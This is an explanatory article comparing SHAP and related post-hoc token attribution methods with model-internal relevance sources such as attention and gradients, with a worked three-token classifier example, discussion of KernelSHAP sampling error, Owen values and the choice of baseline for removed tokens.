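# SHAP and other post-hoc attribution methods compared with model-internal sources of token relevance

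## Token relevance and the places it can be read from

Token attribution explains a particular output of a language model by giving each input token (a word or piece of a word) a relevance score, which is a number for how much the token mattered to that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution more generally as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the features of the input.

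SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of attribution methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its general-purpose form works from outside the model. It removes tokens from the text in many combinations, runs the model on each reduced version, and estimates each token's contribution from the outputs. Other methods take their scores from inside the model, using attention weights, gradients, or parts that the developers trained for this purpose.

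Such scores can help people find out what a model relies on. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of a hiring model. If the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" is important for a recommendation, the model may be biased, and the scores can point to this even if nobody suspected it.

### From text to logits

Most language models today are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented and tested mainly on machine translation. A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. The list has 512 entries in the original model and 768 in the base version of BERT, a text model common in attribution research. The transformer adds information about the token's position, and each layer in a stack then revises the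 list. The revised list is the token's hidden state, which comes to carry information about the surrounding words as well as the token itself.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From each hidden state the layer computes three further lists, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the state with three learned matrices. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, which gives one raw score per position. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights summing to 1. These are the attention weights. The new content for the position is the average of all the values, weighted in this way. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

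Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where gradients are extremely small, which hampers training. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, write the same operation for a single position i as uᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and vⱼ is the value at j.

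An attention head is one such calculation, with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer. BERT-base has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for even a short sentence, and anyone who wants a single number per token has to decide how to combine them.

The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the incoming hidden state through a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. An attention weight is therefore one of several things that determine how much a token influences the output. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes attention weights as a model-internal signal that does not directly determine the output. Researchers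 have disputed for years how much the weights explain.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of a final hidden state with a learned vector for each possible next token. Each product is that token's raw score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A text classifier does the same with a few classes instead of a vocabulary. Classifiers built on BERT usually represent the whole text by the final hidden state of a special classification token placed at its start.

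### What a relevance score measures

A relevance score needs a target and a unit. Sarpong and Commey point out that neither is obvious for a large language model, because its output is a sequence rather than a single number. The target could be the logit of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The unit could be a token, a sentence or a retrieved document. Research on text classifiers usually uses one logit as the target and single tokens as the unit, which gives one score per token.

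*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Guide Labs, defines the relevance of token i as the logit on the full text minus the logit when token i is replaced by a baseline that represents absence. A positive score means that the token raised the logit. Gradient methods start instead from the rate at which the logit changes when the token's embedding moves very slightly. The two measures can differ because a logit may barely respond to a small change in the embedding and still drop sharply when the whole token is removed.

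The relevance assigned to a token depends on the definition and method chosen. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" ranked highest by the size of the gradient, but lowest when they multiplied the gradient by the embedding. It also ranked lowest under LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on randomly masked copies of the text. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to associate names with a label could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

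This result is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since each method rests on its own assumptions. This is right mathematically, but if someone offers a method as an account of what the model relied on, that claim can be tested, and the method should be held to it.

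### When the explanation is provided for, and what it reads

The literature commonly divides explanations into post-hoc and intrinsic. Madsen et al. (2024) define the intrinsic approach as designing a model so that the explanation is part of its architecture, and the post-hoc approach as producing a model without regard to explanation and creating explanations after training. Both definitions concern timing, but in practice the labels also suggest that post-hoc methods view the model from outside while intrinsic methods look at its internals.

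*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a widely useful survey, combines the timing of an explanation and its access to the model on one scale. It arranges methods in columns by how much information they use, from black-box methods, which only evaluate the model, through gradients and word embeddings to full knowledge of the weights. All of these count as post-hoc. The last column, headed "intrinsic", is for methods tied to a specific architecture. SHAP is at the black-box end, attention is at the intrinsic end, and integrated gradients is in between. This layout works as an overview, but *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of search systems, keeps timing and access separate. It allows for post-hoc methods with no access to a model's parameters and post-hoc methods with full access.

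With the two questions separated, the main methods fall into place as follows.

| What the method reads | Explanation added after training | Explanation provided for by design |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Kernel SHAP; removing one token at a time | Token removal in a model trained on masked text |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients; GradientSHAP | Gradients of a model trained to be locally linear |
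| Quantities from the forward pass | Attention weights of an ordinary transformer; LRP; DeepSHAP | Attention weights that the designers meant as the explanation |
| Structure trained for explanation | – | Concept bottlenecks |

SHAP belongs in more than one cell. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual description of SHAP as a black-box method that modifies the input and observes the prediction. That fits Kernel SHAP, which works with any model. But *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee's original paper also contained versions for particular kinds of model, including one for deep networks that borrows from an earlier technique, DeepLIFT. This version, DeepSHAP, needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and GradientSHAP uses gradients. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "SHAP" alone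 what a method had access to.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. Its rules keep the total constant from layer to layer. LRP is in the row for forward-pass quantities because the relevance it assigns depends on activations from the forward pass, although it computes that relevance in a backward pass.

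A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-readable concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone", that the model's prediction must pass through. If the last step is additive, the logit splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus a remainder. Converting these concept scores into token scores requires a further step.

Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, belongs in the top right cell because its training suits a method that sees only outputs. To score a token, the user replaces it with a mask and compares two logits, much as with any other model. But Steerling-8B's training constantly included masked text, so a missing token is a familiar input. Madsen and colleagues also observe that a gradient is a good guide to a larger change only if the model is close to linear over that range, and that ordinary training does not encourage this. Regularizing a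 model toward linearity would be the by-design counterpart for gradients.

Attention causes the most confusion because it is internal to the model, but using it to explain token relevance can still be post-hoc. The forward pass uses the attention weights, but an ordinary transformer isn't trained to make them show which tokens matter, and a person who turns them into relevance scores does so after the fact. Vaswani and colleagues chose attention for its computational efficiency, its parallelism, and the short paths it gives to long-range dependencies. They mention only as a "side benefit" that it could make models more interpretable. Suzuki and colleagues classify a method based only on attention matrices as post-hoc explanation, together with SHAP, LRP and integrated gradients.

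Madsen and colleagues (2024) instead classify attention in older, recurrent networks as intrinsic, because the architecture forces the model to form an explicit weighted sum. They explain that the weights are still not token scores, because the sum runs over intermediate representations, and the recurrent network that produces them can first mix or move information between positions. A large weight on the fourth position therefore need not mean that the fourth word was important. Transformers also mix positions in every layer, so the same problem applies to any layer above the first. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should be verified by the same tests as for post-hoc methods.

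*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that companies that sell access to a proprietary model through an interface don't give customers its gradients or attention weights. Those customers can use only the first row of the table, and only the developer can decide whether they get anything from the table's right-hand column.

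### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output, from its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, as people often do, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation.

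An experiment by Bastings and colleagues provides a case where the plausible highlight and the correct one differ. They inserted an invented token, "#0" or "#1", into copies of film-review sentences, labelled each copy according to its token regardless of what the review said, and added the copies to the normal training data. BERT models trained on this mixed data scored close to 100% on test texts where the inserted tokens determined the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The researchers therefore knew which token decided the output. A correct highlight for such a model would fall on "#1", which a reader might mistake for a glitch, rather than on a sensible-looking word such as "delightful".

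On the short review sentences, gradient times embedding ranked the planted token first for 29% of the texts. The plain size of the gradient, which other researchers had dismissed as too crude, did so for 99%. However, gradient size is not the best method in general. On an older recurrent network, gradient times embedding found the single planted token every time, and gradient size did badly once the shortcut consisted of two tokens.

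Because the researchers planted the token, they knew which token the explanation should identify. For ordinary models the correct answer is unknown, and human ratings of explanations can't supply it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings measure plausibility, since anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would perform better even though every score was meaningless.

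Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important tokens and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, so how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, so they consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

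### A classifier with three tokens

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a sentiment classifier has one attention head, and each value is a single number. Its output is a logit, positive for a favourable review and negative for an unfavourable one. On the text "not good film" it has these quantities:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
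|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.3 | −8 | −2.4 |
| good | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0.3(−8) + 0.2(2) + 0.5(0) = −2, which gives a probability of about 12% that the review is favourable. These three terms account for the whole output because the classifier has no residual connection, feed-forward network or further layers.

The classifier drops a masked token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Real transformers have the same mechanism. Vaswani and colleagues block a position by setting its raw score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it zero weight and divides all the attention among the other positions. In the classifier, masking "good" changes the weights of "not" and "film" to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the output falls to 0.375(−8) + 0.625(0) = −3. When all three tokens are masked, there are no weights left to rescale, so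 the output for the empty text must be stipulated, and here it is 0.

Which token mattered most to the score of −2 depends on the method used to measure relevance, even though every number in the model is known. "Film" has half of the attention but a value of zero. "Not" has less attention but by far the largest value, and "good" moves the score in the opposite direction.

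## How SHAP scores the tokens of a text

SHAP treats a text as a cooperative game, in which players earn a joint payoff and a rule divides it among them. The players are the tokens. A coalition S is the subset of tokens left in the text for one run of the model, and a value function v assigns it a number v(S), usually the model's output on the reduced text.

Adding token i to a coalition S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the token's marginal contribution. This contribution depends on which tokens are already in S. In the three-token classifier, adding "good" raises the output by 2 when the text is empty, by 4 when it is "not", by about 0.57 when it is "film" and by 1 when it is "not film". A single relevance score for "good" has to combine these four contributions.

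### The Shapley value and its axioms

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging a player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join. For a text with a set D of d tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that lack token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the tokens of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the tokens before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders in total. With three tokens the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. These orders serve only to average the contributions, and the tokens that remain keep their places in the text.

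The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms at once. One of them, efficiency, requires that the scores of all tokens sum to v(D) − v(∅), the model's output on the full text minus its output on the empty text. Shapley's original games gave the empty coalition a payoff of zero. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that an empty string is a valid input to a language model, so they use the model's actual response to it as the reference point.

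Symmetry requires two tokens to get equal scores if adding one to any coalition that contains neither has the same effect on the model's output as adding the other. Two copies of the same word may not meet this condition, because a transformer's output also depends on token position.

The null player axiom gives a score of zero to a token that never changes the output, whatever else is in the text. A token that does change the output can also score zero, if it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others so that the changes average to zero.

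Linearity means that when games are added, each token's scores add too. If the value function is the logit for "favourable" minus the logit for "unfavourable", each token's score is the difference between its scores for the two logits. The axiom does not extend to nonlinear transformations, such as converting logits to probabilities. Naudot and colleagues leave linearity out of their analysis because they never add games.

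All four axioms apply only to how SHAP divides the values v(S) among the tokens. They place no constraint on what the user substitutes for a removed token, although that choice affects the values.

### The three-token classifier worked out

The classifier rescales its attention weights after each removal. For "not good" they become 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 0.6(−8) + 0.4(2) = −4. For "good film" it is (0.2/0.7)(2) = 4/7, or about 0.57. The eight coalitions have these outputs:

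| Tokens left in | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −8 |
| good | 2 |
| film | 0 |
| not, good | −4 |
| not, film | −3 |
| good, film | 4/7 |
| not, good, film | −2 |

There are six orders in which the tokens can join, and each row below shows what every token adds when its turn comes.

| Joining order | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −8 | +4 | +2 |
| not, film, good | −8 | +1 | +5 |
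| good, not, film | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| good, film, not | −2.57 | +2 | −1.43 |
| film, not, good | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −2.57 | +0.57 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5.02 | +1.76 | +1.26 |

Every row sums to −2 because adding all the tokens, in any order, changes the output from 0 to −2. The averages therefore also sum to −2, which is why the Shapley value satisfies efficiency.

Leave-one-out scoring removes one token at a time from the full text. It gives "not" −2 − 4/7 = −2.57, "good" −2 − (−3) = +1 and "film" −2 − (−4) = +2. These scores sum to about +0.43, while the output is −2. Each score is a token's contribution when it is added last. Only one token can be last in any order, so the three scores come from different orders and need not sum to the change in output from the empty text to the full one.

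Leave-one-out scores can add up to more or less than the total payoff. Naudot and colleagues show the first case with a game in which two players earn 1 together and nothing alone. Removing either player loses everything, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. If either of two tokens is enough on its own to earn the full payoff, as "awful" and "dreadful" might be in a review, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value gives each player or token half of the payoff in both cases.

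"Film" has a value of zero in the classifier but scores positive under both methods. It takes half of the attention, most of which would otherwise go to "not". Adding "film" to "not" alone lowers the weight on "not" from 1 to 0.375 and raises the output from −8 to −3. Adding it to "good" alone dilutes a positive word and lowers the output by 1.43. Its average effect is positive because the strongest word it dilutes is negative. "Film" pulls the output toward zero from either side, though a reader could easily take its score of +1.26 to mean that the model treats the word as praise.

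The products of attention weight and value also sum to −2, so efficiency alone doesn't determine what the scores should be. Both sets of scores are correct because they measure different things. The products divide up the classifier's output for the full text, where "film" contributed nothing to the sum. The Shapley values describe how the classifier responds to eight different texts, and its output across them depends partly on whether "film" is present.

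### The explanation as an additive model

Lundberg and Lee brought the Shapley value together with other attribution methods by treating an explanation as a model in its own right. This explanation model takes a list of zeros and ones, one for each token, that records which tokens are present, and computes

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Each token that is present adds its score to a starting value φ₀, regardless of which other tokens are present. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, produce explanations of this form. They then set three properties that the scores should have.

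Local accuracy means the explanation model matches the original model on the full text, so φ₀ plus all the scores equals the output. Missingness means a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a token adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as it does in another, its score in the first model is no lower than in the second. For example, if a developer raised the value of "good" in the toy classifier from 2 to 3, "good" would add more to every coalition, and its score could not fall.

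Lundberg and Lee used earlier theorems in game theory to show that only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. But the Shapley values are unique only for a fixed rule that turns each list of zeros and ones into a reduced text, so two people who mask tokens differently can get different values.

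Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP scores with people's judgments. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either fever or cough, but only 2 if the patient had both. In another, three men earned a joint profit equal to the best score among them, and their scores were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. Leave-one-out would give each symptom −3 and distribute only $1 of the $5 profit. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The participants knew the full rules of these small games, so the study is good evidence that people find the Shapley division fair, but it doesn't show whether scores for a large network are faithful.

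Local accuracy is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. The additive model with scores of −5.02, +1.76 and +1.26 matches the toy classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty text. But it predicts −5.02 for "not" alone, where the classifier gives −8, and +3.02 for "good film", where the classifier gives 0.57. No three fixed scores could reproduce all eight of the classifier's outputs. Formal results set further limits on what additive scores can show.

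### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula needs the output for every coalition, and a text of 20 tokens already has more than a million. KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression problem, in which the additive model is fitted to the outputs of all coalitions. The weight of a coalition S is

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

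where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which means that the fitted model must match those two outputs exactly.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and on the empty one, to get v(D) and v(∅).
2. Draw n coalitions at random, each with a probability proportional to its weight.
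3. Build the reduced text for each coalition, run the model on it and record the output.
4. Find the scores that minimize the average of (v(∅) + Σφᵢ − v(S))² over the drawn coalitions, where Σφᵢ adds up the scores of the tokens in S, under the condition that all d scores sum to v(D) − v(∅).

Since heavier coalitions are already more likely to be drawn, the regression counts every draw equally. The last step has a closed solution, so nothing needs training. It uses a matrix A, which records how often each pair of tokens was present together, and a list b, which holds for each token the average of v(S) − v(∅), with draws that lack the token counted as zero. The scores are

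φ = A⁻¹(b − c·1)

where 1 is a list of ones and c is the constant that makes the scores sum correctly.

The weight is largest for very small and very large coalitions. In a text of ten tokens, a coalition of one or nine tokens has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has about 0.0014, some 70 times less. As a result, 39% of the draws come from just 20 of the 1,022 possible coalitions, those that include or leave out exactly one token. The weights follow from the Shapley formula, which gives every coalition size the same total weight when it scores a token. That total is split among 252 coalitions at size five but only ten at size one. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer the intuition that the effect of a single token is most visible at these extremes. A coalition of one shows what a token does alone, and a coalition that lacks one token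 shows what its removal does to an otherwise complete text.

With three tokens, all six coalitions between empty and full have the same weight of 1/3, and the regression can be done by hand. Each score is the midpoint between the token's effect alone and its leave-one-out score, plus a constant, the same for every token. The midpoints are −5.29 for "not", 1.5 for "good" and 1 for "film". They sum to −2.79, so the constraint adds 0.26 to each, which gives −5.02, 1.76 and 1.26, the same values as before.

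LIME also uses a weighted regression, but its weights are chosen heuristically. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual choices, the regression does not recover the Shapley values.

### Sampling error and the exact value

For a given model, text and value function, the Shapley values are fixed numbers. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that SHAP values have no uncertainty once every coalition has been evaluated. An estimate from a sample of coalitions depends on which ones were drawn.

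If KernelSHAP draws only four coalitions for the toy classifier, the scores depend on which four it draws. With "not", "good film", "good" and "not film", the regression gives −5.29 for "not", 1.5 for "good" and 1.79 for "film". With "not", "good film", "film" and "not good", it gives −5.29, 2.29 and 1 for the same tokens. "Film" therefore scores higher than "good" in the first estimate and much lower in the second. Both estimates sum to −2 because the regression imposes that sum on any sample, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

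Covert and Lee measured this error for a model that predicts income from census data by repeating the estimation 250 times. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed their conjecture that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. The sampling error comes entirely from interactions between tokens. Without them, the regression would recover the exact scores as soon as the sample contained enough different coalitions to determine them.

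Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which every drawn coalition comes with its complement, the coalition of all the tokens it lacks. In their experiments, this reduced the variation. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, describes paired sampling as a simple way to improve KernelSHAP.

On text, the sampling error can be large. Yang, Yin and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times, with different random seeds, on each of 500 restaurant reviews classified by a BERT model (*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, 2023). With 200 samples per review, the average rank correlation between two runs was 0.16, and two runs shared only about one of their top five tokens. The correlation rose to 0.37 with 2,000 samples and 0.63 with 8,000. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.76 with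 8,000 samples.

Agreement was worse for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can strongly affect a label, and that a small sample may miss the combinations that matter. They also warn against judging stability by the numerical difference between two sets of scores, because with 25 samples the mean squared difference was close to zero but the rank correlation was only 0.04.

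A developer can detect this problem by repeating the calculation with another seed and reduce it with more runs. Neither step tests whether the value function was sensible, since more runs only bring the estimate closer to the exact answer for the game the developer chose.

### Removing neighbouring tokens together

The SHAP software library often uses a different method on text, called the partition method. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older notebook from its documentation, gives this method as the default for text and images, and ferret, a separate library for explaining text models, also uses it by default. The method arranges the tokens in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, which join into larger ones until one group covers the whole text. The method then removes and restores whole groups.

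The partition method computes Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes two stages, in which the groups first play against one another as single players and the members of each group then divide its share by the Shapley rule. The partition method repeats this at every level of the tree. It therefore averages only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

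An older version of SHAP's *_partition.py* starts by splitting the text into two groups and running the model on each alone. A group's credit is the average of what it adds to the model's output when the other group is absent and when it is present. The code then splits each group in turn, again under both conditions, until it reaches single tokens.

If the tree for the toy classifier first joins "not" with "good", the average leaves out the two orders in which "film" comes between them. The second row below shows the scores averaged over the other four orders. The third row shows the scores for a tree that first joins "good" with "film".

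| Method | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −5.02 | +1.76 | +1.26 |
| Owen values, "not good" as a group | −4.89 | +1.89 | +1.00 |
| Owen values, "good film" as a group | −5.29 | +1.89 | +1.39 |

All three rows sum to −2. They differ because of interactions between tokens. Each row is exact for its own set of permitted orders, so none of the difference is sampling error. According to the SHAP documentation, Owen and Shapley values are identical for linear models.

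Grouping tokens in a balanced tree makes the number of model runs grow with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each extra token. Groups can also keep phrases together, so fewer of the texts given to the model have words missing at random. According to the documentation, a group always gets the credit it would have had as a single feature, however its members behave when separated. In the example, "not good" gets −3 in total, as it would if it were one token, whereas its two Shapley values sum to −3.26.

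The choice of tree matters more when the method stops before it has split every group. The older code stops after 500 runs by default, too few to reach every token in a text of more than a few dozen tokens. It first splits the groups where the output changes most. Any credit still attached to a group at the end is divided equally among its tokens. If the calculation for the toy classifier stopped after the first split, the −3 for "not good" would be divided into −1.5 for each word, and "good" would appear to count against the film. Identical scores for a row of neighbouring tokens may therefore mean that the method did not split their group. According to the notebook, the library's partition, permutation and exact methods all give the same answer with unlimited runs, provided they use the same tree.

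### Setting the value function

Even a classifier has more than one possible value function, so scores are hard to interpret if they are reported without their scale. The calculations above used the logit. With the toy classifier's probability of a favourable review instead, the full text has a value of 0.12 and the empty one 0.50, and the Shapley values become −0.56 for "not", +0.18 for "good" and +0.001 for "film". The score of "film" was more than two-thirds that of "good" on the logit scale, but it is almost zero on the probability scale because the softmax flattens differences between extreme logits. For example, adding "film" to "not" raises the logit from −8 to −3, but the probability only from 0.03% to about 5%.

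When a model generates text, its output is a whole sequence, which may change completely when input tokens are missing. One solution is to fix the answer in advance and measure how likely the model is to produce it. The SHAP library feeds the fixed answer to the model token by token and records the log odds of each next token, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that token's probability. Each token of the answer then has its own set of scores for the input tokens.

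SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* uses the input "I know many people who are Russian." and the fixed answer "They love their vodka!" The log odds of the answer token "vodka" are −9.30 with the input masked and −6.92 with the full input. "Russian" gets a score of +2.65, and no other token's score exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. When "Russian" is replaced, "Greek" scores only +0.16 and "American" scores −0.52. The example exposes a stereotype in the model. But the full input only raises the probability of "vodka" from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so the scores explain a word the model would rarely have chosen. This is possible because the user can fix any answer.

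This approach needs access to the model's probabilities. If an interface returns only text, the value function can instead measure how similar each new answer is to the original. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* describes how the library uses a second language model to approximate the log odds. Naudot and colleagues convert both answers into embeddings and take the cosine of the angle between them. A token's score then measures how much that token helps keep the answer close to the original. Similarity is a looser target than probability, because two answers can be similar in wording and topic but differ in the one word that matters to the user.

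A value function can also address a narrower question, such as when a model that answers questions about images ignores the image. To study this, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used a value function that measures how far a coalition moves the model's answer probabilities toward those it gives from the text alone. A positive score means that a token moves the model toward its text-only answer. Only the question and the parts of the image count as players, while the instructions and formatting stay in place for every coalition.

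Language models usually sample their answers, so the same reduced text can also produce different answers on different runs. The Shapley calculation uses each coalition several times, and efficiency holds only because the coalition's value enters the total with both signs and cancels. Naudot and colleagues prove that if the model generates a fresh answer each time, the terms need not cancel and the scores may no longer sum to v(D) − v(∅). They restore the sum by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. The stored answers are still random draws, so repeating the whole calculation can give different scores that still satisfy efficiency. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces this variation but requires more runs.

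## What stands in for a removed token

Removing a token means running the model on a different text, and the baseline determines which text. In the three-token classifier, removed tokens have so far not been replaced by anything. If a placeholder instead takes the removed token's position and attention weight and adds its own value to the sum, the Shapley values for "not good film" depend on that value.

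| What replaces a removed token | Output with all tokens removed | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; its attention goes to the other tokens | 0 | −5.02 | +1.76 | +1.26 |
| A placeholder with value 0 | 0 | −2.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| A placeholder with value −2 | −2 | −1.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 |

In all three rows, the classifier's output for the full review is −2 and the scores satisfy the Shapley axioms. With a placeholder value of 0, each token's score is its weight times its value. "Film" scores zero because removing it no longer frees any attention for "not". With a placeholder value of −2, a text made up only of placeholders also gets −2, so the three scores must sum to zero. "Film" now ranks above "good" because it has more attention and so replaces more of the unfavourable placeholder.

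### Five substitutes

Most removal-based methods for text use one of five substitutes. For each, the table shows what the model receives when a user removes "good" from "not good film" and what the resulting score measures.

| Substitute | What the model receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not film" | How does the output differ for the shorter text? |
| Mask or unknown-word symbol | "not", the symbol, "film" | What if the model knew that a word stood here, but not which one? |
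| Zero or padding embedding | "not", a vector meant to be empty, "film" | What if this position carried no content? |
| Blocked attention | "not good film", with "good" out of reach | What if no other position could read this one? |
| Sampled word | "not bad film", "not long film" and so on | What if another plausible word stood here? |

Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), which applies SHAP to table rows written out as text, gives the example of removing the token "5" from "Age: 50". This leaves "Age: 0", so the model responds to an age of zero rather than a missing age. TabSHAP therefore leaves out the whole field. Deletion also shifts the positions of later tokens and requires tokenizing the text again, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead.

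There is no agreed symbol for a missing word. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the unknown-word token, and *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses the padding token, which normally fills out short texts in a batch. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask symbol, because models like BERT learn its embedding as a stand-in for random words, so it should ideally be equally close to every word. The paper treats the padding embedding as untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning.

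*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask but suggests the opposite cause, that training may have changed the padding embedding. It reports a model's output for texts made up entirely of mask symbols or entirely of padding symbols, which should be near zero if the symbol is neutral. The output was 0.07 for 100 mask symbols and 1.12 for 100 padding symbols. For a single symbol, however, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask was hardly more neutral than padding on very short texts.

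### Texts unlike the training data

A model trained only on complete texts has to extrapolate when tokens are missing from its input. Its output may then change because the gap is unfamiliar as well as because the word is gone. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they are unlike the data the model learned from. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) raised this objection to methods that replace tokens with zeros.

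Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, made the objection more precise. They grant that, for a given trained model, replacing the token does cause the change in output, but people expect a relevance score to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words, whose predictions a user then explains by replacing each word with a mask symbol. Every score compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The output for the mask depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings, so the scores do too.

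Removing words from a text can make its embedding easy to tell from the original's. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener et al. (2020) trained a separate classifier to distinguish the embeddings of altered texts from those of the originals. It did much worse on texts with whole sentences removed than on texts with words removed, and on the former it often barely beat guessing. Removing larger units therefore reduces this problem, but it doesn't give scores for single tokens.

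Hase and colleagues also compared substitutes directly. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with blocked attention and the mask symbol. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask did. Replacements sampled from a language model were often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

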